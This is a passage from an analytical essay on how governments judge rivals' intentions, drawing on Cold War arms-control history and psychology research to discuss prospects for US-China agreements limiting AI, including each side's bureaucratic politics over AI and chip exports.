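Some Soviet officials may have thought that the Americans were cheating too. The FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its programme, which it had actually ended in 1969. A book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggests that this may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. After interviewing former officials, Leitenberg concluded in his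 testimony that the false information had not affected the decision to break the convention. Either way, giving it to a government that was about to sign a ban without inspections was reckless.

The United States was right to distrust the Soviet Union here, and no amount of skill at reading Soviet leaders would have removed the danger. It was lucky that it had already given up biological weapons for its own reasons and could rely on nuclear deterrence, so it lost little by complying. A country that paused its best AI research under a ban this weak could lose much more.

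### How Gorbachev changed American minds

The INF Treaty did not require Americans to believe that the Soviet Union had become friendly, though many came to believe it over the next two years.

Gorbachev's first attempts to win over Reagan's officials failed. In August 1985, five months after he took power, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The officials answered that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, so it would lose little by pausing. Their objection matches Kydd's model, in which expansionist states can imitate a conciliatory step if it is too small.

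Later steps required larger sacrifices. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw 50,000 men, 5,000 tanks and river-crossing units from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A leader who planned to invade West Germany would have needed those tanks and units, while one who only feared an invasion could spare them more easily. This difference made the cuts a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes.

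Some Americans remained suspicious. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, warned that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth later argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that Gorbachev had little choice, attributing the Soviet retreat largely to economic decline. The Soviet Union was spending a far larger share of its income on its military than the United States, and could not keep this up.

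If decline would have forced any Soviet leader to make the same cuts, they revealed little about what Gorbachev wanted. Suppose an American official thought there was a 0.3 probability that he was security-seeking, and that a security-seeking leader would make the cuts with probability 0.6. If an expansionist leader would make them with probability 0.05, the official should raise her estimate to 0.84. But if decline raised that second probability to 0.4, her estimate should rise only to 0.39. (These numbers are invented.)

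Soviet decline explains well why Gorbachev needed to save money. It explains less well why he gave up the forces most useful for an attack, or why he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, when earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary and Czechoslovakia. He was probably both sincere about Europe and short of money. Whatever his motives were, having 5,000 fewer tanks made an invasion harder.

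But in 1990 and 1991 Gorbachev lied to Western leaders about biological weapons. An American who judged him only by his troop cuts would have believed him. Judging him by the lie alone might have led the United States to refuse to sign the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons.

### Able Archer 83

NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons from 7 to 11 November 1983 in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations were already bad. Two months earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. According to a popular account, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was preparation for a real attack and came close to striking first.

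That account rests heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board disagreed, and found that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that obtained the board's report, took it as proof that the scare was real.

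Miles (2020) used archives from the Soviet Union's former allies in *The War Scare That Wasn't* and reached the opposite conclusion. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and a spy inside NATO headquarters reported no sign of war. The KGB's project for detecting a surprise attack, which supposedly raised the alarm, was still in development. Its planners were arguing about which signs to count, such as full car parks at the White House and the mass slaughter of livestock, and did not settle on a list of 292 until 1986. When the Politburo met on 15 November, four days after the exercise, it discussed only domestic matters.

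Miles makes a strong case that Soviet leaders did not consider a first strike. He is less able to rule out fear at lower levels, since the KGB's archives remain closed and an American general saw Warsaw Pact forces raise their alert level. The National Security Archive (2025) has since published records on the scare that the State Department had quietly deleted from its official history. The two accounts are partly compatible, because some commanders could have prepared for war while the Politburo paid no attention.

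American officials could not tell at the time how frightened the Soviets were by the Able Archer exercise, and historians with far better evidence still disagree. But a week later Reagan wrote in his diary, without mentioning the exercise, that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. His new belief that they were afraid probably did more good than knowing exactly what had happened that week would have done.

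### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

A large data centre is about as easy to see as a missile silo, but counting its chips does not show what they are used for. Biological laboratories are a closer match for AI training than missile silos are. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that any country with a large pharmaceutical industry has equipment and expertise it could use to make weapons.

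AI is also far more useful to business than missiles are. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control depends on how easily inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and it is deeply embedded in both sectors. Aircraft posed the same problems between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships but not bombers, because factories that made airliners could soon make bombers too. Coe and Vaynman mention a possible solution, a ban on all motor vehicles and aircraft, civilian as well as military. Inspectors could easily have checked such a ban, but no country would have accepted the economic loss. A ban on all large data centres would also be easy to check, but would cause a similar loss.

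Rough equality may matter as much as satellites did. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, it had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have kept the Soviets behind. By 1972 they had caught up. China today, with fewer chips and weaker models than the United States, is closer to the Soviet position of 1964, and Beijing would probably see a freeze on AI much as Moscow saw that one.

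This complicates McGuire's prediction that China will negotiate once it is further behind. After the Cuban crisis exposed Soviet weakness, Moscow signed the hotline and test-ban agreements but also began a huge missile build-up. McGuire could reply that Gorbachev made concessions when the Soviet Union was losing the competition. But by then the Soviet economy had been stagnating for years, whereas China's leaders still think they can catch up.

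Rapid progress makes AI harder to limit than nuclear weapons. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years. McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months, and at that rate they would double about seven times during talks of the same length. The Krasnoyarsk dispute took six years to resolve, which was tolerable only because the radar was unfinished. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that can gain a decisive advantage quickly needs much closer watching.

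Finally, McGuire argues that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. They have had one frightening nuclear crisis, but it was with the Soviet Union. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, and that October China's leaders left Beijing because they feared a Soviet nuclear attack. They opened border talks with Moscow and later improved relations with Washington, but they signed no arms control agreement with either, which shows that a nuclear crisis does not always lead to arms control.

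McGuire also gives the Cuban crisis too much credit. Washington and Moscow had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and in 1959 they signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions there and allowed inspections. By the time Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted a test ban, their experts already knew which tests each side could detect from outside the other's territory and where the two governments disagreed about inspections. American and Chinese officials have much less to build on. In September 2026 they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, but if a disaster made both governments want limits on AI, their experts would still have to work out what to limit and how to check compliance.

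## Does it make sense to speak of what China or the United States intends?

China's regulators, spies and generals want different things from AI, and in November 2026 two members of Trump's cabinet openly disagreed about how hard to press China over chips. People who write that China wants to catch up in AI, or that the United States wants to stay ahead, nonetheless treat each country as a unitary actor with one set of aims. Kydd's model does the same by giving each state a single row of payoffs.

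The assumption that a government has a single intention is still useful, because outsiders rarely know who argued for what, and a government either signs an agreement or does not. Speaking of what China intends makes sense when its leader has settled a question and can make everyone else comply. It misleads when an analyst takes one official's words as the whole government's position, or treats one agency's act as proof that another agency lied.

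### Routines and bargains

The political scientist Graham Allison set out two alternatives to treating a state as a unitary actor in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Some of what a state does reflects organisational routine rather than its leader's intentions, because large organisations mostly do what they have practised. Soviet crews in Cuba built their missile sites to the standard layout used at home and did not camouflage them, although the operation depended on secrecy. The crews were probably following the manual, since it is hard to see why Khrushchev would have chosen this.

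The second is bureaucratic bargaining. Officials see different parts of a problem, want different things and have unequal power, so they may end up with a policy that none of them would have chosen.

Lower-ranking people can also act without orders. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and some of Kennedy's advisers thought Khrushchev had escalated deliberately.

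Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison understated leaders' responsibility. A president chooses the officials who do the bargaining and decides whom to listen to, so the president's own aims still explain a good deal of what the government does.

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) found similar bargaining over China's energy projects. A ministry and a province held the same rank, so neither could give the other orders, and a project could stall until the top leaders stepped in or all the agencies involved agreed. Scholars call this system fragmented authoritarianism because the Party allows no rivals but authority below its top leaders is divided.

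### Who has a say over AI in China?

The table draws mainly on two guides to the Chinese bureaucracy, Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The last column is partly inference from each body's job and past conduct.

| | Role in AI | What it mainly wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence, and testing for cyber weaknesses | To protect Party rule and keep out foreign spies |
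| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Control of online content and, more recently, of other AI risks |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) | Coordinates AI policy and runs the AI Plus programme | Growth, computing power and wide use of AI |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses and technical standards | Strong manufacturers and domestic hardware |
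| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises top leaders and funds research | Breakthroughs in technologies that China must now import |
| Foreign Ministry | Speaks for China abroad | A large role for China in global rules |
| The army | Looks for commercial advances it can use | Military advantage |
| Local governments | Subsidise companies and build research parks | Jobs, investment and prestige |
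| Companies | Build the models | Customers, chips and light regulation |

The responsibilities of the senior Party leaders above these bodies are not neatly divided either. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration. Ding Xuexiang oversees science policy and, on paper, the planning agency. But He Lifeng, who negotiates with Treasury Secretary Bessent, used to run the planning agency, and his protégé runs it now.

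The agency leading China's AI policy has also changed. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the science ministry led from 2017, when China wanted fast development with few rules. The Cyberspace Administration took over around 2020, during a crackdown on technology companies. China's leaders gave the planning agency a larger role after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed that the country had fallen behind.

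A foreigner who took the Cyberspace Administration's draft chatbot rules of April 2023 as a statement of what China intended would have been wrong within three months. The draft would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars published suggested changes, and Baidu, which had opened its chatbot to invited users a month earlier, lobbied quietly. The final rules in July were much softer.

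If China ever agreed to limit AI training, cities that had spent years competing to attract AI companies would have to help enforce the limit against those companies.

### The American quarrel over chips

| | Power over AI | Position on chips, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Can direct the departments | Trump took neither side in public, while National Security Council staff backed tighter limits |
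| Treasury | Leads the AI talks with China, but does not issue chip licences | For closing loopholes |
| Commerce | Licenses chip exports, runs the blacklist and houses the government's main AI testers | Cautious, for fear of a trade fight |
| Congress | Writes laws and summons officials | Members of both parties wanted stricter enforcement |
| AI laboratories | Build the models and decide when to release them | Anthropic's head wanted tighter limits |

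The quarrel was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. According to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, since the autumn of 2025 to blacklist the company. Unnamed sources told Curi and Caputo that Bessent confronted Lutnick about it just after the midterm elections, and that he promised to "look into it". The Commerce Department denied that the conversation took place.

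Bessent then made the dispute public. He said on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the trade representative had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). Three days later, the Commerce Department issued the rule against large rentals of computing power, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

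Trump did not take a side, telling reporters that some people did not want to insult China, others wanted to get "down and dirty", and neither view was wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). But *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) cites an earlier Washington Post report that Trump had told Lutnick to pursue restrictions on Nvidia's chips and that Lutnick had resisted. Trump later said Lutnick "might have delayed" to avoid a "blow-up with China", and ruled out firing him, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*.

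Krasner's objection applies here, because a president who keeps an official after such a delay has at least tolerated it. The delay is therefore some evidence that Trump put good relations with Xi ahead of enforcement, though weaker evidence than an order from him would have been.

American policy could look contradictory even on a single company. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,868 fairly advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, though not every approval led to a sale. The approvals included 75,000 chips for Alibaba, which the Pentagon says has links to the Chinese military. Bessent, who was the hawk in the quarrel over Megaspeed, said after the summit that older chips needed no further limits. He also leads the talks with Beijing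 and was content with the existing rules on direct sales.

A Chinese analyst who assumed that the United States acts as a single actor might conclude that Washington had waited until the eve of the summit to humiliate Xi. Beijing seems to have avoided this mistake. In The Straits Times, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advised Xi's team to "negotiate night and day" with the "friendly pockets" of the administration. But this approach may make an American official who argues for restraint look like Beijing's friend to his colleagues.

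### Mistaking one voice for the government

Suppose a Chinese diplomat promises that China will not use AI agents to attack foreign power grids, and a unit of the Chinese army later does so. The diplomat may have meant the promise and had no authority over the army. An American who thinks of China as one person will instead conclude that the promise was a lie. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) named six Chinese bodies at the Geneva meeting, but not the army or the Ministry of State Security.

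Something similar may have happened in January 2011, when China tested a new stealth fighter hours before President Hu Jintao met Robert Gates, the American defence secretary. Gates asked about the flight and came away thinking that the civilians in the room had not known about it, though they could have been pretending.

We can illustrate how much this matters using Bayes' rule and invented numbers. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 0.3 probability that Chinese leaders are sincere, and that insincere leaders would break the promise with probability 0.8. If sincere leaders could always control the army, they would break the promise only by accident, say with probability 0.1. One breach should then lower her estimate of the probability that they are sincere to about 0.05.

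Now suppose there is an even chance that sincere leaders cannot control the army, in which case the army breaks the promise with probability 0.6. The same breach should then lower her estimate only to 0.16. But the probability that China keeps the promise also falls, from 0.41 to about 0.34. She should therefore expect less from the agreement before she signs it, but after a breach she should think somewhat better of Chinese leaders than she would if sincere leaders were sure to control the army.

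The opposite mistake is to take a private laboratory's views for its government's policy. Chinese state media did this with Amodei's essay in September. Asia Society explains that this reading is tempting because American laboratories work closely with the government, which can make them look like part of the national security state. Since 2024, for instance, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting.

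But there is good evidence that Anthropic does not speak for the White House. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher, Collin Burns, took charge of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Asia Society reports that the White House forced him out after four days because he had worked for Anthropic.

American policy matched only some of the proposals in Amodei's essay. He asked for a slowdown, which Trump refused, and for action against Chinese companies that used data centres abroad, which Washington took two months later. A Chinese analyst using the essay to predict American policy should therefore have asked which proposals had support in the Treasury, the White House or Congress.

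### Unwilling or unable?

Seth Center, who led the American team in Geneva, complained that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not suit a new and fast-changing subject like AI. Other Americans who took part in earlier talks told Hindustan Times that it is hard to make sure Chinese participants can negotiate rather than just recite talking points.

If they are right, we can learn less about China's intentions from the Geneva talks than it first seems. A delegation ordered to bring up export controls would have done so whether or not its members, or even Xi, feared runaway AI. The script is still evidence of what the people who wrote it thought important, but in 2024 they may have known little about AI.

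Asia Society argues more broadly that weak bureaucracies limit cooperation on AI even when leaders want it. In both countries, expertise in testing advanced models and the power to make decisions belong to different people. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the American government, but companies submit their models voluntarily and it cannot block a release. China's nearest equivalent, CnAISDA, does not test models itself. Under these conditions, Trump and Xi can open a channel by endorsing talks, but that does not give their governments a way to turn the talks into working agreements.

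Weak institutions can also make honest requests look suspicious. Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to judge whether it is safe, but officials in Washington may see this as an attempt to get American technology. Two technical agencies that trusted each other's methods could perhaps agree on a test that revealed less about the model.

Asia Society does not claim that mistrust is unimportant, but it could have stressed more that China's lack of an agency to study whether AI might escape human control may reflect low concern as well as low capacity. Governments build institutions for things they care about. If Xi thought that AI might soon escape human control, he could order an agency to study it tomorrow, though the agency would need time to hire experts and learn to test models.

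Several observations would help an American official tell a government that will not keep its word from one that cannot:

- Whether Beijing punishes those responsible. It cracked down on the companies that were secretly making CFC-11, which suggests poor control more than bad faith.
- Whether the breaches stop after Xi learns of them. If they continue for years, inability becomes a weaker excuse.
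- Whether the offending agency had agreed to the promise. If the army helped to draft it, the army can hardly claim ignorance.

The remedies also differ. Penalties may deter a government that cheats on purpose, but a government that cannot control its agencies needs better monitoring at home and negotiators with the authority to commit those agencies. A government may also pretend to lack that control. Negotiators everywhere claim that domestic politics limits what they can concede so that they can get better terms, as Robert Putnam described in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). An American delegation that blames Congress should expect the Chinese to suspect this tactic.

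### Does Xi make China a unitary actor?

Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote about China when its leaders shared power more than they do now. Since 2012 Xi has removed rivals, purged generals, ended the presidential term limit and moved decisions from ministries to Party commissions. In 2023, for example, the science ministry became the office of a new Party commission on science and technology. One could argue that Xi's wishes are now China's intentions, at least on major questions.

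If this is right, agencies should comply quickly once Xi has decided something, and quarrel at length only where he has not. Some events fit this well. In 2021 Beijing all but destroyed the private tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. In December 2022 China abandoned its strict Covid controls within weeks, although protests and local governments' lack of money had also made them hard to sustain.

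In February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, and the American secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing that both governments wanted. China called the craft a weather balloon that had blown off course. President Biden later said that Xi had not known it was there. If Biden was right, one part of the Chinese state could damage a policy Xi cared about without telling him, even at the height of his power.

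AI policy is divided too, but partly because Xi wants it that way. Asia Society says he has split responsibility for AI among several senior leaders so that they check one another. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told Hindustan Times that China might be ready to set up a Party "leading group" on AI, which would bring the agencies together. The divisions suggest that, as of September 2026, Xi had not yet required everyone to follow his position on controlling advanced AI. They do not show that he is weak, since he could probably create such a group whenever he liked.

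These are only a few cases, and Sheehan admits that outsiders' accounts of Chinese turf wars are partly informed speculation. Even so, the cases suggest that Xi could commit China to a large and visible limit, such as a cap on the chips in its biggest data centres, and make most officials obey it. He would have much more trouble preventing small secret violations by a company or an army unit. He also depends on subordinates for information, and they may hesitate to tell him that a programme he has praised is dangerous.

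Americans who want to know what Xi intends therefore need to reach the people who advise him. Sheehan finds that officials used to dealing with foreigners often lack power, while those with power often have little experience with foreigners and little desire to meet them.

### When the leaders change

American intentions change on a timetable. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026), and have signalled that they will push for stricter chip controls. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) has announced that Lutnick is due to testify before a Senate committee on 17 December. Trump leaves office in January 2029. Chinese officials can read the candidates' statements without knowing which candidate will replace him.

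China changes leaders less often and with less warning. Zhuang Rongwen has run the Cyberspace Administration since 2018, and the White House has changed hands twice in that time. But Xi is 73 and has named no successor. He could win another term at the Party congress due in 2027 and govern well into the 2030s, or he could fall ill next year. The concentrated power that lets him commit China today would also make it easier for a successor to reverse his commitments.

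Officials below the two presidents matter too. Asia Society reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after Biden left office, mainly because it relied on diplomats and White House staff rather than agencies with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models. The current talks rely heavily on Bessent and He Lifeng. Bessent has only a small staff to coordinate the other American agencies, so the talks could lose momentum if he left, even if neither president had changed his mind.

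## What errors do people make when they judge a rival's intentions?

Suppose in one week China offers to let foreign inspectors count the chips in a large data centre and stops exporting a metal that American factories need. An American official could misjudge China's intentions in at least five ways.

| Error | What the observer does | How the official goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror-imaging | Assumes that the rival sees the world and reasons as the observer does | She would offer inspections only if she feared runaway AI, so she decides that Beijing fears it |
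| Attribution bias | Explains the rival's hostile acts by its character and her own side's by circumstances | She blames the export ban on Chinese aggression, and American chip controls on necessity |
| Overestimating coordination | Treats separate acts as parts of one plan | She decides that Beijing made the offer to distract from the ban, though two ministries acted independently |
| Reactive devaluation | Thinks less of a proposal because the rival made it | She concludes that inspections must favour China |
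| Wishful thinking | Believes something because she wants it to be true | She believes the offer is sincere because the alternative is an arms race |

Heuer (1999) warned CIA analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* against filling gaps in their knowledge by assuming that a foreign government would do what the United States would do. American officials had made this mistake before India's 1998 nuclear tests, when they expected the country's new government not to test because doing so would bring sanctions.

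People who mirror-image see a rival as too much like themselves, while those who show attribution bias see it as too different. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner visited the Soviet Union and found that Russians had much the same distorted picture of Americans as Americans had of them, according to *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026). He called this a "mirror image", but both groups were mostly showing attribution bias rather than mirror-imaging.

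Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes how governments overestimate a rival's coordination. The CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999) says that people who see a coherent plan behind everything a foreign country does also become too confident that they can predict what it will do. Jervis also wrote that governments tend to credit their own policy when a rival does something they welcome and blame the rival's character when it does something they don't. An American hawk might credit chip controls if China accepted inspections and blame the Communist Party if China refused, so neither result would count against the controls.

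In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues showed how strong reactive devaluation can be. They asked pedestrians near San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers said that Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it was fair or good for the United States. When they said that Gorbachev had proposed it, 44% did.

Some suspicion of a rival's proposal is reasonable, because governments rarely propose terms that hurt them, but terms that help China can also help the United States. Abbe reports that American negotiators often assume their interests are opposed to their counterpart's on nearly every issue, which leads them to ask fewer questions about the counterpart's interests and judge those interests less accurately.

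### Does it help to take the rival's point of view?

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek used 2016 survey experiments in China and the United States to look for attribution bias. They gave respondents two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. In both countries, people thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Chinese respondents judged American intentions much more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones.

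The researchers then tested a popular remedy by having some respondents consider how the other side saw the situation before choosing a policy. This made the Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory Chinese step with one of their own. But it led the Chinese respondents to see a conciliatory American step as a sign of weakness and made them more inclined to escalate.

Someone who already thinks a rival is hostile will imagine a hostile point of view when trying to see the rival's side, and may be more frightened afterwards. Chinese people are not generally bad at taking another person's perspective. Abbe describes a laboratory task in which people had to remember which objects a partner could see. American students failed to take full account of the partner's view in 24% of trials, while Chinese students almost never made that mistake. Other researchers found similar errors in British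 and Taiwanese participants, so this difference may depend on the task.

The survey results are now 10 years old, and American opinion of China has worsened since 2016. Abbe suspects that Americans might now react more as the Chinese respondents did. The respondents were also ordinary citizens rather than officials, though this may matter less than expected. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions.

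Other attempts to reduce suspicion have done little better. Mark Bell and Quek ran surveys in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, according to HKU's *Faculty members*, a University of Hong Kong web page. They prompted people to think about four things that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma:

- the difference between offensive and defensive weapons
- trade between the two countries
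- nuclear weapons, which make an attack on either country very dangerous
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's

None of these seemed to make people feel much less threatened.

Some evidence points the other way. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reuses data from Chinese and American experiments, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, but it is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports that people who can see issues as other countries do are more willing to support international agreements, although party loyalty weakens the effect. Supporting an agreement is also easier than deciding how to respond to a rival's warships.

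People may also try to see a rival's point of view and get it wrong. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, surveyed 839 Americans and assigned each one issue, climate change or illegal immigration. Half rated how their issue might hurt them on nine scales, such as physical harm and financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Guessers did better than chance only if they thought the issue dangerous themselves, though the others' wrong answers were still closer to the truth than random ones would have been. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not help significantly.

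If this applies to AI, a Chinese official who thinks runaway AI is remote will struggle to understand why some Americans fear it, even if he tries hard. He may then settle on a motive he finds easier to imagine, such as containing China. An American who has never worried about a mass movement toppling her government will have similar trouble understanding Chinese fears of one.

### What leaders and intelligence services notice

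Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports to learn how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's intentions, and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. She found strong evidence that officials relied on whatever their own beliefs and jobs led them to notice. The evidence that they relied on a rival's costly actions or on changes in its armed forces was mixed.

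Leaders relied heavily on their impressions from meeting the rival's leaders in person, and often ignored their own experts' evaluations. Intelligence services counted weapons, partly because they had trained people to do that. Yarhi-Milo expects officials who begin as hawks to dismiss a conciliatory act even when it requires a sacrifice, perhaps as a trick or as something the rival had to do to save money. Some Americans saw Gorbachev's troop cuts this way.

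Personal impressions and counts of AI chips are both weak evidence of whether China would keep an agreement to limit AI. Trump and Xi have met several times since 2017, so each has had many chances to form a vivid impression of the other, but Xi can be charming whatever he intends. Their intelligence services are probably counting the other country's chips, but a data centre has many uses.

Yarhi-Milo's research shows that leaders and analysts look at different things. It does not show which of them a president should believe, because she did not try to establish whether the officials were right.

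A leader's advisers may not correct these habits either. Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups initially judge an adversary to be more determined than individuals do, and then revise that estimate less when new information arrives. In three other large experiments, groups were as prone as individuals to several biases, including reactive devaluation. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as badly as like-minded ones.

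### The missile gap and Munich

In late 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, though it probably had four.

The early estimates were partly judgments about intentions. Analysts could not see the missiles, so they estimated how many Soviet factories could build and assumed Soviet leaders wanted about that many as soon as possible. Khrushchev had decided to build only a few of his clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model. He encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates.

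The American build-up that followed left the Soviet Union far behind, which was probably one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962. American analysts then made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet missile building for much of the 1960s.

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, trusted Hitler too much. After their first meeting in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". At Munich two weeks later, Chamberlain agreed that Germany could take part of Czechoslovakia, and Hitler signed a declaration that the British and German peoples wished never to fight each other again. Hitler occupied Prague the following March.

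This looks like wishful thinking, strengthened by the kind of personal impression that Yarhi-Milo describes. But Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), used British records to argue that the government had recognised the German threat years earlier and made concessions mainly to gain time to rearm. They are probably right about much of British policy in the 1930s, but their argument explains the letter less well, because Chamberlain had little reason to deceive his sister. He may have wanted time to rearm and also believed that he might not need it.

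The Americans learned of their mistake from satellite photographs before it led to war, while Chamberlain learned of his when German troops entered Prague. In AI, a hawk's mistake might waste years in which the two countries could have reached an agreement, while a dove's might let China take the lead. It is hard to say in advance which mistake would be easier to reverse.

### Do biases favour hawks?

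Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, and Jonathan Renshon, a political scientist, think that psychological biases give hawks an unfair advantage. In *Why Hawks Win*, they listed the biases that psychologists had discovered over 40 years and claimed that almost all favour conflict over concession. After the claim caused some controversy, they defended and expanded it in *Hawkish Biases* (2009).

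Renshon and Kahneman (2017), in *Hawkish Biases and the Interdisciplinary Study of Conflict Decision-Making*, define a hawkish bias as one that makes people more suspicious and aggressive during a conflict, and less trusting when the two sides try to settle it. Attribution bias makes a rival look more hostile than it is, and reactive devaluation makes its offers look worse. People also take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a leader who is losing may gamble on escalation rather than accept a modest defeat.

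Overconfidence is another example. *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* quotes their account of a war game in which players ranked themselves against the others, then made decisions over six rounds. The players were overconfident on average, and the most overconfident were the most likely to attack.

Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer have since found more support for the idea in an experiment with time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, the writings of Cold War officials and a case study of Reagan. People who relied on intuition tended to favour retaliation and standing firm, while those who thought carefully tended to favour diplomacy.

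One objection is that the list of biases leaves out some that favor doves. People often prefer a harm caused by inaction to an equal harm caused by action, which could make a leader slow to confront an aggressor. Wishful thinking can favor either side, since it can lead a general to expect a quick victory or a prime minister to expect that he will not have to fight.

Dominic Johnson argues in *Strategic Instincts* (2020) that biases can be useful when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. For example, a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is better than one that misses a fire. He thinks British leaders were slow to recognise the danger from Hitler partly because they attributed his behaviour to Germany's circumstances, such as its harsh treatment after the First World War. Churchill blamed Hitler's character and was right. However, a false alarm between two nuclear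 powers could do as much harm as a missed threat, so the comparison with smoke alarms may not hold for the United States and China.

Kahneman and Renshon accept that hawks are sometimes right, and note that British doves were wrong before the Second World War. Their claim that hawks win more often than they should is difficult to test because it depends on how often rivals really are dangerous. The experiments show that people lean towards suspicion in situations invented by researchers, but not that suspicion of a particular government is excessive.

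### A biased judgment can still be true

People on both sides of the AI debate sometimes assume that finding a bias behind a belief refutes it, even though people can reach true beliefs for bad reasons. A dove might say that hawks distrust China only because of attribution bias, and a hawk might say that doves trust China only because they want to. Americans who thought the worst of the Soviet Union may have been prone to attribution bias, but they were still right about its biological weapons.

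A biased judgment is weaker evidence than an unbiased one, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much weaker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability that China is expansionist is 0.5, and an analyst reports that a new Chinese policy is hostile. A careful analyst would report this with probability 0.9 if China were expansionist and 0.2 if it were not, so her report should raise the estimate to 0.82. For an analyst with a strong attribution bias, those probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6, so his report should raise the estimate only to 0.6. His report is still weak evidence that China is expansionist, and discovering his bias is no reason to lower the estimate below 0.5.

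### How these errors affect arguments about AI

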